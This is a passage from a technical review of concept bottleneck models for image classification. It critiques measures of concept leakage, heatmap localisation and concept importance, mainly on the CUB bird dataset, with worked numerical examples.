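| Model | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
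|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% |
| CBM with grouped filters | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% |

The concept embedding model has the highest accuracy but the lowest integrity, so the integrity score measures something other than accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that models with higher integrity respond more strongly to interventions, gaining more from true values and losing more from false ones. This holds between the grouped model and the concept embedding model. But the grouped model's gain from true values approached but did not exceed that of the plain CBM, which has lower integrity. Each result comes from a single training run. The grouped model's score also depends on the number of groups, falling from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64.

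A larger response to both true and false values is consistent with a label predictor that relies more on its concepts, but Huang and colleagues note that it doesn't establish the cause. They don't present the score as a direct measure of leakage.

### Is leakage always a defect?

Most researchers think leakage should be removed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the usual view that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead, because a model without it loses accuracy when its concept list is incomplete.

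He illustrates this on CUB, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM classified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3 per cent. The two models' concept AUCs were nearly equal, at 93.9 and 93.7 per cent. The hybrid's training objective included the loss that remains after all concepts are corrected.

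Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention replaces, and the rest of the representation contains all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The first condition is hard to compute or train for directly. He suggests that networks tend to meet it anyway when training includes full corrections, because reading a concept from the place where it is entered is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, he trained an otherwise ordinary network with corrections applied to 22 of its units and no penalty for concept errors. The units still learned to predict their concepts, with an average AUC of 81 per cent.

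He compared the five largest weights for each species to test whether the hybrid uses its concepts as a conventional model does. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM, about as many as two independent CBMs share with each other (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that critics need to specify what kind of interpretability such a model lacks.

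One answer is that the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. The five largest weights can all belong to concepts while 500 smaller weights on other units together decide the label. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 points must come largely from those units, which a user can't inspect by name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But although an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, it can fully explain why a model that uses only those concepts chose its label, even if that label is wrong.

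His evidence on corrections is stronger, since it refutes the claim that leakage always makes them useless. However, part of that evidence is the hybrid's larger area under the intervention curve, and a model that starts 26 points ahead has an advantage on that measure before anyone corrects a concept. Verghese and colleagues have also shown that partial corrections can do harm in models that nearly meet his conditions.

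Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem and advise developers to train several classifiers on the true concepts first. If none is accurate enough and no more concepts can be annotated, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model with that dataset. This advice makes sense for a hospital that needs to know everything behind a diagnosis. A hybrid may be better for someone who mainly wants an accurate classifier that accepts corrections, as long as nobody presents its concepts as the complete reason for the label.

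### A concept read from the wrong place

Leakage scores, like intervention curves, are the same for a predictor that recognises "red wing" from the wing and one that infers it from the shape of the head, provided that both output the same concept scores. If those concept scores always equal the true values, concepts-task leakage, interconcept leakage and the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues are all zero for both predictors.

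Those three measures use only concept scores, true values and labels. The concept integrity score also uses the network's internal responses, but it averages them over the whole image, which discards their position. A group of filters that responds only to heads can therefore be perfectly coherent for "red wing" if the two features always occur together.

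## Heatmaps, and scores for whether they fall on the right part

To check whether a "red wing" score comes from the wing, researchers usually make a localisation map, a heatmap that gives each region of the photograph a number for how strongly that concept score depends on it. The map describes only the concept predictor, so it would look the same if the label predictor ignored the concept when choosing a species.

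### From one concept score to a heatmap

The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how much the concept score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Nguyen and colleagues describe gradient maps as noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of several slightly altered copies of the photograph.

Gradients also miss evidence once a score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises with one pixel's brightness, reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and then stays there. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by following the score along a path:

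1. Choose a baseline image that contains no evidence, such as a black picture or random noise.
2. Create a series of images that change gradually from the baseline into the photograph.
3. Compute the gradient for every pixel in each of these images and take the average.
4. Multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the baseline.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, the whole score. In general, the numbers for all pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. But the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, which is a serious drawback for a concept such as "black wing".

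Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer is a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 cells for a photograph 224 pixels wide, and each cell holds a list of numbers called channels. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the concept score with respect to every channel in every cell.
2. Average each channel's gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel.
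3. In each cell, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the products.
4. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Here is a made-up case with two channels for the concept "red wing":

| Cell over | Channel 1 (weight 0.5) | Channel 2 (weight −0.2) | Total | Value in map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Head | 6 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
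| Water | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |

The map peaks on the head, so a researcher would suspect that the model infers the colour of the wing from the head.

For many CBMs this calculation is exact at the level of the grid. If the concept predictor averages the grid and applies one linear layer, the cell totals in step 3 add up to the concept's logit minus its bias. Matching the grid to the photograph is less certain, because each cell in a standard deep network can draw on most or all of the image, so the "head" cell may contain information from the wing. Saralajew and colleagues point out that deep feature maps need not line up with the input. They avoid this problem with a network in which each feature depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they can identify the patch behind a score without any heatmap method.

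### Maps of wings and legs

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues drew heatmaps for both jointly and independently trained models. In both, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. The "wing pattern" map was an average of the maps for each possible value, such as solid, spotted and striped. For "leg colour", they tried plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and the map missed the leg each time. They used training photographs for which both models had predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain the misplaced maps.

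The independent model's concept predictor never receives the species label in training, but it can still do well by recognising the species, because CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, got similar maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a concept's score among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels, keeping the total constant. The relevance was generally spread over the whole bird, and the eyes stood out most often. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent and sequential models scored "brown crown" at 0.997 and "pointed wings" at 0.998, and the maps for the two concepts looked alike. Furby and colleagues infer that the models use the same features to predict different concepts. A predictor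 that recognised the wren and filled in its typical attributes would do the same.

### What the R² comparison measures

Margeloiu and colleagues also report a numerical comparison, but it concerns the label predictor. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each concept contributed to the predicted species in the sequential model, the joint model and a reference predictor that receives the true concept values. They then computed R², which is 1 if one set of contributions fully accounts for the variation in another and 0 if it accounts for none.

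| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Sequential model and reference | 0.47 |
| Joint model and reference | 0.24 |
| Sequential model and joint model | 0.07 |

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the models use their predicted concepts as proxies for information about the species.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists this R² as a quantitative check, alongside the visual comparison of concept heatmaps with the true regions, and describes it as a correlation between saliency maps. This placement is misleading because the reference predictor never receives a photograph. Its "map" is a list of 112 numbers, one for each concept, with no locations. A model could therefore have an R² of 1 and still predict every wing concept from the head.

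A low R² is also hard to interpret as evidence about the label predictor, because the models receive their concepts in different formats. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline. With a baseline of zero, an absent concept contributes nothing in the reference predictor, where its value is 0, but it can contribute a lot in a model that uses logits, where its value is negative.

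Furby and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they applied LRP to the label predictors of four models. In the independent model, and in a joint model with concept scores between 0 and 1, only concepts predicted as present counted in favour of the species. In the sequential model, and in a joint model without that restriction, absent concepts often counted in favour and present ones against. They do not establish the cause. Logits may be part of it, since a negative logit times a negative weight is evidence for a class.

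### Why looking at heatmaps is weak evidence

A paper can print heatmaps for only a few photographs, and readers can't tell how typical those examples are. Readers also have to judge by eye whether a blurred patch of colour is "on the wing". Nguyen and colleagues warn that diffuse maps can lead people to read too much into the highlighted regions.

A more basic problem is that a heatmap may not reflect the model at all. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sanity check in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and redrew the maps. The maps should have changed, because a randomised network has learned nothing, but with many methods they looked much the same. This suggests that those maps mostly trace shapes in the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of chest X-rays in which common methods such as Grad-CAM often failed tests of reproducibility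 and of sensitivity to the model's weights.

The "wing pattern" maps are open to the same doubt. A map covering the whole bird could mean that the concept predictor recognises the species from its overall look, or that the map method mainly follows the bird's outline. Margeloiu and colleagues compared three methods but did not randomise the model. They doubted that existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks and called for better ones. Yet their abstract states that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space", which the maps give reason to suspect but do not establish.

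### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the inspection of single pictures with a count over the dataset. (They are a different team from the one behind the concept integrity score.) For each image with a given concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all birds are about the same size.
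2. Draw the localisation map for the concept and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Find the hottest point and place a box of 90 × 90 pixels around it.
4. Count a hit if the annotated body part lies inside the box.

The concept trustworthiness score is the hit rate for each concept, averaged over all concepts:

S = (1/C) × sum over concepts c of (hits for c / images with c)

C is the number of concepts tied to a body part. With CUB's keypoints, a peak counts as a hit if it lies within 45 pixels of the keypoint both horizontally and vertically.

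Huang and colleagues tested five kinds of CBM on five pretrained convolutional networks and three pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The table averages their results. In the hard CBM, the label predictor receives yes-or-no concept values.

| Model | Score, convolutional | Score, transformers | Task accuracy, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 22.7% | 12.6% | 79.3% |
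| Hard CBM | 24.2% | 13.0% | 79.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 30.1% | 14.9% | 78.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 39.6% | 13.2% | 79.8% |
| Part-prototype CBM | 45.2% | 33.1% | 81.2% |
| Part-prototype CBM with three added modules | 67.3% | 45.3% | 81.5% |

Task accuracy hardly varies, while the localisation score varies by a factor of three or more. The original CBM scores only 11.7 to 26.2 per cent, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that most of its concepts are untrustworthy. An average hit rate can't show that, because a score of 25 per cent could come from a quarter of the concepts being right every time or from every concept being right a quarter of the time.

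If the cropped images are 224 pixels wide and high, a common input size, the original CBM does somewhat better than chance on convolutional networks and no better than chance on transformers. At that size, the box covers 16 per cent of the picture, so a peak placed at random would hit a keypoint near the middle 16 per cent of the time, and one near the edge less often.

The low transformer scores may be partly due to how the heatmaps were made. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, for all the earlier models, and Nguyen and colleagues consider this family of methods unsuitable for vision transformers because these models lack convolutional layers. But the part-prototype model, which doesn't need Grad-CAM++, also scored lower on transformers.

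### What the part-prototype model changed

Huang and colleagues blame the poor localisation on average pooling, which averages all cells of the feature grid into one vector before the model predicts any concept. Their model skips this step. It learns 2,000 prototypes, each a short vector meant to represent a part of an object, and compares every prototype with every cell. The highest similarity becomes the prototype's activation, and a linear layer predicts the concepts from these activations. The map for a concept is the average of the similarity maps of its ten most important prototypes.

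Three added modules improve the maps further. Cross-layer alignment makes the similarities between cells in the last layer match those in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels. Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and trains the feature grid to change in the same way. Prediction alignment pulls together the map centres of concepts that share a body part and pushes apart those of concepts that don't. On the smallest convolutional network, the score rose from 44.6 to 51.2 per cent with cross-layer alignment, to 57.6 when prediction alignment was added, and to 62.8 with all three.

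These gains don't come from a like-for-like comparison with the older models, because the part-prototype model produces its own maps and the others rely on Grad-CAM++. Prediction alignment also trains the maps that the score evaluates, using information about which concepts belong to the same part but no part locations. The added modules still raise the score within the part-prototype design, where the map method stays the same.

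### Pointing, distance and overlap

The trustworthiness score is a relative of an older test called the pointing game, which counts a hit if the hottest pixel falls inside an annotated box:

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

CUB has keypoints but no boxes for body parts, so Furby and colleagues measured the average distance from the hottest pixel to the keypoint. This distance was around 100 pixels for their independent model with LRP maps, on images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so 100 pixels is a poor result, particularly as the keypoints all lie on the bird.

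A stricter pointing test appears in the work of Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*. His model divides the image into 32 × 32 patches and learns one attention map for each of 12 body parts. Every wing concept has to use the features that the wing map selects, every beak concept those that the beak map selects, and so on. A hit requires the hottest patch to lie within one patch of the keypoint, so at most 9 of the 1,024 patches count. During training, an extra loss can pull the centre of each map towards its keypoint. Ramachandram varied the number of photographs that supplied keypoints for this loss:

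| Training photographs with keypoints | Task accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.0% |
| 27 | 88.5% | 52.8% |
| 539 | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| 5,394 | 88.9% | 70.4% |

Keypoints on 27 photographs raised pointing accuracy by almost 45 points but task accuracy by only two, so task accuracy alone gives little indication of whether the maps fall on the right part. The model uses these maps in its own calculation, unlike a heatmap drawn afterwards. A wing concept may still depend on more than the wing, because the patch features come from a vision transformer, in which patches exchange information before the attention map selects any of them.

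Pointing accuracy and distance can rank models differently. Ramachandram measured pointing accuracy from the hottest patch of the map and distance from the map's weighted centre. When he replaced the human keypoints with automatically generated ones, the model had a pointing accuracy of 10.8 per cent and an average distance of 6.7 patches. A version with no keypoints and no prior knowledge of where parts usually lie had a lower pointing accuracy, 2.9 per cent, but a shorter distance, 6.0 patches. A map that always centres on the middle of the bird is never very far from any part, so it can have a short average distance even if it rarely falls on the right part.

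*Keypoint emphasis* uses the whole map instead of one point. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) defines it as the average heat in circles around the annotated parts divided by the average heat on the rest of the object. A ratio above 1 means that the map is hotter on average around the parts than elsewhere on the object. Because the circles surround all annotated parts, a "red wing" map centred on the head could still score well. To test a single concept, the ratio would have to be restricted to one part.

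### Overlap in the locality-aware CBM

Label-free CBMs need a different procedure because their concepts come without annotations. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, marked body parts, car parts and skin lesions by hand in 300 images from each of three datasets and 100 from a fourth. They drew Grad-CAM maps for concepts that the language model GPT-4o judged to be present, and kept the region where the map reached at least half its maximum. They then compared this hot region with the annotations:

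- **Inclusion** is the share of concepts whose hot region contains the annotated point.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area shared by the hot region and the annotated box, divided by the area that the two cover together.
- **REP** is the shared area divided by the area of the box.

(The concept location metric of Aysel and colleagues applies much the same rule as inclusion to a model's most important concepts.)

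Their own model learns one prototype for each concept, using CLIP to judge which concepts suit which patch of the image. A training loss then pushes the regions that influence a concept score towards the regions that resemble its prototype. The table compares this locality-aware model with a standard label-free CBM:

| Dataset | Inclusion, label-free | Inclusion, locality-aware | IoU, label-free | IoU, locality-aware | REP, label-free | REP, locality-aware |
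|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65.3% | 72.4% | 28.3% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet animals | 56.9% | 82.4% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 40.8% | 70.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 38.3% | 71.6% | 18.2% | 30.4% | 26.8% | 53.2% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | 86.6% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 46.0% | 49.9% |

Some of the improvement comes from larger hot regions. Inclusion and REP never fall when a region grows, but IoU falls when the added area lies outside the box. On the animal photographs, inclusion rose by 25 points but IoU by only 2. For a box with an area of 1, the locality-aware model's average figures give a shared area of 0.70, a combined area of 0.70 / 0.286 = 2.45, and a hot region of about 2.15. The same calculation gives a hot region of 0.96 for the label-free model. Averages don't describe any single image, but they suggest that the locality-aware model's hot regions were about twice as large.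 The case for better localisation is stronger on cars, where IoU rose by 12 points.

Jeon and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM, for which Srivastava and colleagues labelled concepts with an object detector. It scored below the ordinary label-free CBM on all three measures in all four datasets. The detector had located each concept in the training images, but the concept predictor could still learn to predict it from other parts of the image.

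There are two reasons to be cautious about this test. The locality-aware model's training loss is applied to a quantity calculated almost exactly like a Grad-CAM map, so the model learns to produce the kind of map that the test evaluates. Jeon and colleagues also selected concepts using the procedure from a separate precision test, which starts with the concepts that contribute most to each model's decision, so the models may have been tested on different concepts. A further test on all of CUB, with human concept labels instead of GPT-4o's, gave the same ranking, with inclusion of 75.8 per cent for the locality-aware model, 59.8 for the label-free CBM and 51.2 for VLG-CBM.

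### Different scores for the same model

The choice of box and crop can determine whether a map counts as correct. For example, a bird might take up half the width and half the height of a photograph 224 pixels across, with the map for "red wing" peaking 30 pixels to the right of the wing's keypoint and 20 pixels below it. Cropping the photograph to the bird and enlarging it back to 224 pixels across doubles these distances to 60 and 40 pixels, assuming the peak stays at the same place on the bird.

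| Rule for a hit | Whole photograph | Cropped and enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint inside a 50-pixel box | Miss | Miss |
| Keypoint inside a 90-pixel box | Hit | Miss |
| Keypoint inside a 130-pixel box | Hit | Hit |
| Peak within 15% of the bird's diagonal | Miss | Miss |

In the whole photograph, a 90-pixel box covers about two-thirds of the area of a 112-pixel bird, so a peak almost anywhere on the bird can count as a hit for almost any part. Huang and colleagues crop the birds to avoid this problem. The rule in the last row avoids it by making the tolerance depend on the size of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues use this rule and call it PCK@0.15 (percentage of correct keypoints). They also leave out cases in which the keypoint is hidden or the model doesn't predict the concept. Such exclusions can change a score as much as the box does.

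The score also depends on the method used to produce the heatmap. When Furby and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the model they had tested with LRP, the average distance to the keypoint was about a third longer than with LRP for most body parts. Plain gradients gave about the same distances as LRP. A paper that used Integrated Gradients would therefore have reported the same model, on the same photographs, as less grounded.

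A heatmap method that gives better localisation scores isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. Furby and colleagues count the shorter distances in favour of LRP, and Huang and colleagues chose Grad-CAM++ because it performed best, which gives the older models the benefit of the doubt. But if a model infers wing colour from the head, a faithful map will peak on the head and score worse than an unfaithful one that peaks on the wing. Evaluators need to establish that a map method is reliable before they use it to judge a model, for example by testing it on a network where they already know which evidence the network uses.

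Even an exact heatmap doesn't show which property of a part the model used. "Red wing", "black wing" and "striped wing" all share one keypoint, so a predictor that predicts the wing's colour from its shape would still get a perfect localisation score. Ramachandram describes cases where the attention map lies on the correct part but the model names the wrong colour.

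## Scores for importance, existence and location

An explanation from a concept bottleneck model usually shows only the few concepts that counted most towards the label, so errors in those concepts matter more than errors in the rest. In 2025, Aysel and colleagues proposed three metrics that take importance into account. The concept global importance metric compares a model's learned weights with a table of which concepts belong to which class. The concept existence metric checks whether the most important concepts for a photograph are present in it. The concept location metric checks whether the heatmaps of those concepts cover the right body part.

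*Multilevel Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, illustrates the existence and location scores with a photograph of a rhinoceros. If "horn" is the most important concept for the label, a horn should be visible in the photograph, and the heatmap for "horn" should have its highest values around the horn.

Aysel and colleagues applied the scores to a post-hoc CBM, which has no concept accuracy in the usual sense because its concept scores have no threshold separating "present" from "absent".

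The model uses ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CUB, with all 112 concepts and a linear label predictor. Of the ten settings tried, those with 50 images on each side of every concept's boundary gave task accuracies between 25.3 and 34.1 per cent, and those with 100 gave between 41.5 and 59.1 per cent. All the results below come from the best model, whose accuracy is close to the 58.8 per cent in the original work on post-hoc CBMs but well below the 75.4 per cent of the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Task accuracy depended so heavily on the number of example images that a larger set might also have changed the model's existence and location scores.

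### Three versions of the concept global importance metric

Let θ be the table of weights, with a row for each concept and a column for each species, and let V be a table of the same shape that records which concepts the annotators assigned to which species. The entries can't be compared directly, because those in V lie between 0 and 1 and a weight can be any number. Aysel and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

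cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated in direction and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For concept j, the three versions of the metric are

weights version = cos(θⱼ, Vⱼ)

scores version = cos(Uⱼ, Vⱼ)

product version = cos(Uⱼ × θⱼ, Vⱼ)

Here θⱼ and Vⱼ are the rows for concept j, each with 200 numbers. Uⱼ contains the concept's average score on the images of each species, and the product multiplies Uⱼ by the weights entry by entry. The weights version concerns the label predictor, and the scores version concerns the concept predictor. The product version combines the two as the model does when it adds up the evidence for a species. Using columns instead of rows gives a score for each species, based on 112 numbers.

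The concept results for the weights version range from −0.63 to 0.64. These five concepts show how far the versions can disagree:

| Concept | Weights | Scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid tail pattern | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Solid wing pattern | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Buff bill | 0.52 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Grey upper parts | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Black eye | −0.63 | 0.82 | −0.33 |

For species, the weights version ranges from −0.02 for the spotted catbird to 0.48 for the Pacific loon. Aysel and colleagues expected a meaningful explanation to score near 1, and they conclude that the low and negative values cast doubt on the explanations of post-hoc CBMs. Nguyen and colleagues similarly read a low value as a sign that the model may rely on concepts that don't match what people expect.

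That reading assumes that a good weight resembles an entry in a table of attributes, but the table describes a species, while the weights have to separate it from 199 others. If two gull species both have white bellies, "white belly" belongs in the table for both but doesn't help tell them apart. Overlapping concepts cause a similar mismatch. "Yellow belly" and "yellow underpart" often occur together, so the label predictor can put most of the weight on either one without changing many labels. In this model, they score 0.20 and 0.40 on the weights version.

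### Identical predictions with different importance scores

The weights version also has a mathematical weakness. This kind of label predictor picks the species with the highest total, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between totals. Adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species changes the cosine similarity but leaves every prediction the same, because all the totals shift equally.

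Suppose that species A and B have red wings and species C does not, so the row of V for "red wing" is (1, 1, 0). The three sets of weights below differ only by a constant:

| Weights towards A, B and C | Cosine similarity with (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, −2 | 0.58 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 1.00 |
| −1, −1, −4 | −0.33 |

Swapping one of these rows for another would not change the label a model gives any photograph, yet the metric would score one row as perfect and another as contrary to human judgement.

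The effect is largest for concepts that most species share. If a concept's weights average zero over all species, its similarity can be at most √(1 − s), where s is the share of species that have the concept. This limit is 0.95 for a concept found in a tenth of the species and 0.32 for one found in nine-tenths.

"Black eye", which has the lowest score, is probably such a concept. It is the only eye colour among the 112 concepts, because no other eye colour was typical of ten or more species. For a concept that every species has, the weights version reduces to the average weight divided by the root mean square of the weights. A score of −0.63 therefore shows little more than that the average weight is negative. Adding a constant to all 200 weights would make the score positive without changing any label.

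Subtracting each row's average before taking the cosine would remove the problem for concepts. This turns the cosine into an ordinary correlation, which is undefined for a concept that every species has. That is reasonable, because such a concept can't help tell species apart.

### The concept existence metric

For a single photograph, the concept existence metric ranks the concepts by importance and counts how many of the first l are present:

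existence(l) = (number of the l most important concepts that are present) / l

Importance here means local importance, the product of weight and score for the predicted species. The invented bird from the first section shows the calculation:

| Rank | Concept | Weight × score | Present? | Existence up to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red wing | 1.80 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Curved beak | 1.20 | No | 1/2 |
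| 3 | Black crown | 0.12 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | Yellow leg | −0.10 | No | 1/2 |

An evaluator averages these values over the test photographs. Only the top few concepts need labels, so a person could check five concepts per photograph instead of 112.

Aysel and colleagues also ranked the concepts by weight alone and by score alone:

| Images | Ranking | Top concept | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
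| All test images | Weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| All test images | Score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| All test images | Weight × score | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Correctly classified | Weight | 48.5% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Correctly classified | Score | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| Correctly classified | Weight × score | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |

They base their argument on the product. When concepts are ranked by it, the most important concept is present in about half of all test images and in 55.4 per cent of correctly classified ones. Task accuracy is 59.1 per cent, so the figure for misclassified images must be about 40 per cent. It is expected to be lower because the top concepts for those images are the ones that support the wrong species.

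Aysel and colleagues do not report how often a randomly chosen concept would be present, which is needed to judge whether 49.3 per cent is low. This baseline equals the average share of concepts that are present. Koh and colleagues reported one present label for every nine absent ones in CUB, which gives a baseline of 10 per cent. It would be 25 per cent if each of the 28 groups of alternative concepts had exactly one present member. The model's top concept is therefore present two to five times as often as a random one.

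A less naive guess would name the same very common concept for every photograph. If "black eye" were present in 90 per cent of the images, always naming it would give an existence score of 90 per cent for the top concept. The 84.3 per cent for the ranking by score is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the ranking could do well by putting a few common concepts near the top every time. The scores version of the global importance metric was highest for "black eye", at 0.82, which suggests that this concept has a high score on most photographs.

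### Absent concepts as correct evidence

The existence metric counts every absent concept near the top of the list as a failure, even though the absence of a feature can be good evidence. Suppose a post-hoc CBM has a weight of −1.5 from "white throat" to a black-throated species, and a photograph of that species scores −0.8 for "white throat". The concept then adds +1.20 to the score for the species. Both the negative concept score and its positive contribution are correct, because the throat is not white and this is evidence for the species, but the concept still lowers the existence score.

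Aysel and colleagues printed six randomly chosen test images with their five most important concepts, and several of the failures fit this pattern:

| Bird | Important concepts marked present | Important concepts marked absent |
|---|---|---|
| American redstart | Plain head, black throat | White throat, white back, mainly white |
| Brown pelican | None | Perching-like shape, yellow nape, multicoloured back, mainly yellow, bill shorter than head |
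| Bronzed cowbird | Black upper tail, black back | White belly, buff upper tail, buff breast |

They call "white throat" incorrect for the redstart because its throat is visibly black, and "bill shorter than head" incorrect for the pelican because its bill is much longer than its head. Both descriptions of the birds are true, but they would also be true if the model had identified the birds by the absence of a white throat and of a short bill. The published results don't include the signs of the weights and scores, which would distinguish correct uses of a concept's absence from mistakes.

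This ambiguity arises when concept scores can be negative. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the product of a score and a negative weight is never positive, so an absent concept reaches the top of the list only when the model has wrongly given it a substantial score, as with the invented bird's curved beak. Furby and colleagues found that the CBMs they examined based their final classifications mostly on concepts predicted as present. The existence metric is therefore a fairer test of an original CBM with probabilities in its bottleneck than of the post-hoc CBM that Aysel and colleagues used it to evaluate.

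A low score does indicate a problem with how an explanation is displayed, because a user who sees "white throat" in a list of reasons will assume that the bird has one. Showing the concept as "no white throat" would correct the explanation without changing the model. A revised metric could then count a concept as correct if the displayed statement is true.

### The zero point of a concept score

Negative post-hoc concept scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of zero does not necessarily mark the boundary between images with and without the concept. That boundary has a direction and an offset, but the projection that gives the score uses only the direction. An image with a positive score can therefore be on the "absent" side of the boundary.

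Moving the zero changes the ranking by importance even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose the invented model gave every photograph a "curved beak" score that was lower by 1, and its bias was higher by 1.5 to compensate. The bird's beak score would be −0.2 instead of 0.8, and its product −0.30 instead of 1.20. The total would still be 1.02:

| | Three most important concepts | Existence, top two | Existence, top three |
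|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Red wing, curved beak, black crown | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Beak score lower by 1 | Red wing, black crown, yellow leg | 1 | 2/3 |

The existence score for the top two concepts doubles, although the two models make the same prediction for every photograph. Such a shift would be artificial in an original CBM, where 0 means "absent", but in a post-hoc CBM neither version is more natural than the other. An evaluator could set the zero point by measuring each score from its concept's boundary, or from its average over the training images, before ranking the concepts.

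Multiplying a concept's score by its weight removes a dependence on scale. Doubling the score and halving the concept's weights leaves the product unchanged, but can move the concept to the top of a ranking by score alone. Aysel and colleagues were therefore right to prefer the product, even though the score alone gave much higher results.

### What counts as existing in the image

Aysel and colleagues describe the labels behind the existence metric as annotations of individual images, but the 112 concepts they use usually come with class-level labels. If the test used those labels, it counted a concept as existing in a photograph whenever the concept was typical of the species.

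In that case, a model that recognised the species and listed its typical attributes could reach 100 per cent, even if half of them were out of sight. A model that described each photograph exactly as the crowdworker did would score much lower. The figures of Saralajew and colleagues imply that the crowdworker marks a concept present and the class-level label marks it absent in about 12 per cent of all image-concept pairs, with the reverse in about 6 per cent. If the class-level labels are "present" in a share p of pairs, then the share of the crowdworker's "present" answers that the class-level labels confirm is

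(p − 0.06) / (p + 0.06)

This is 25 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and 61 per cent if p is 25 per cent. A model that copied the crowdworker's answers and listed the present concepts in random order would have an existence score in that range, which includes the post-hoc CBM's 49.3 per cent. A real model doesn't rank its concepts at random, so the range isn't a strict upper limit. But a model can score about 50 per cent against class-level labels and still describe what is in the picture fairly accurately.

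With instance-level labels, the metric would come closer to measuring what its name describes, but the crowdworkers' labelling mistakes would lower the score of a model that correctly identified the concepts in the photographs.

### Concept activation maps and the concept location metric

The concept location metric needs a heatmap for each concept, and post-hoc CBMs don't supply one. Aysel and colleagues make it with a method that they call concept activation mapping. Like Grad-CAM, it works on the grid of the last convolutional layer, where each cell holds d channels. The map value of concept j in one cell is

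(1/d) × sum over channels of (channel's weight in direction j × channel's value in the cell)

The cell values add up to the concept score, apart from a constant factor. The method keeps negative values, whereas Grad-CAM sets them to zero. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

As Aysel explains, the ideal comparison would measure the overlap between this map and a full outline of the body part, but such outlines are too expensive to collect. The metric uses only the part's centre point:

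location(l) = (number of the l most important concepts whose region contains the centre of their body part) / l

The region consists of the pixels with the highest map values, and the evaluator fixes its share of the image in advance. Unlike the half-maximum rule that Jeon and colleagues used, a fixed area prevents a diffuse map from scoring higher just because its high values cover more of the image.

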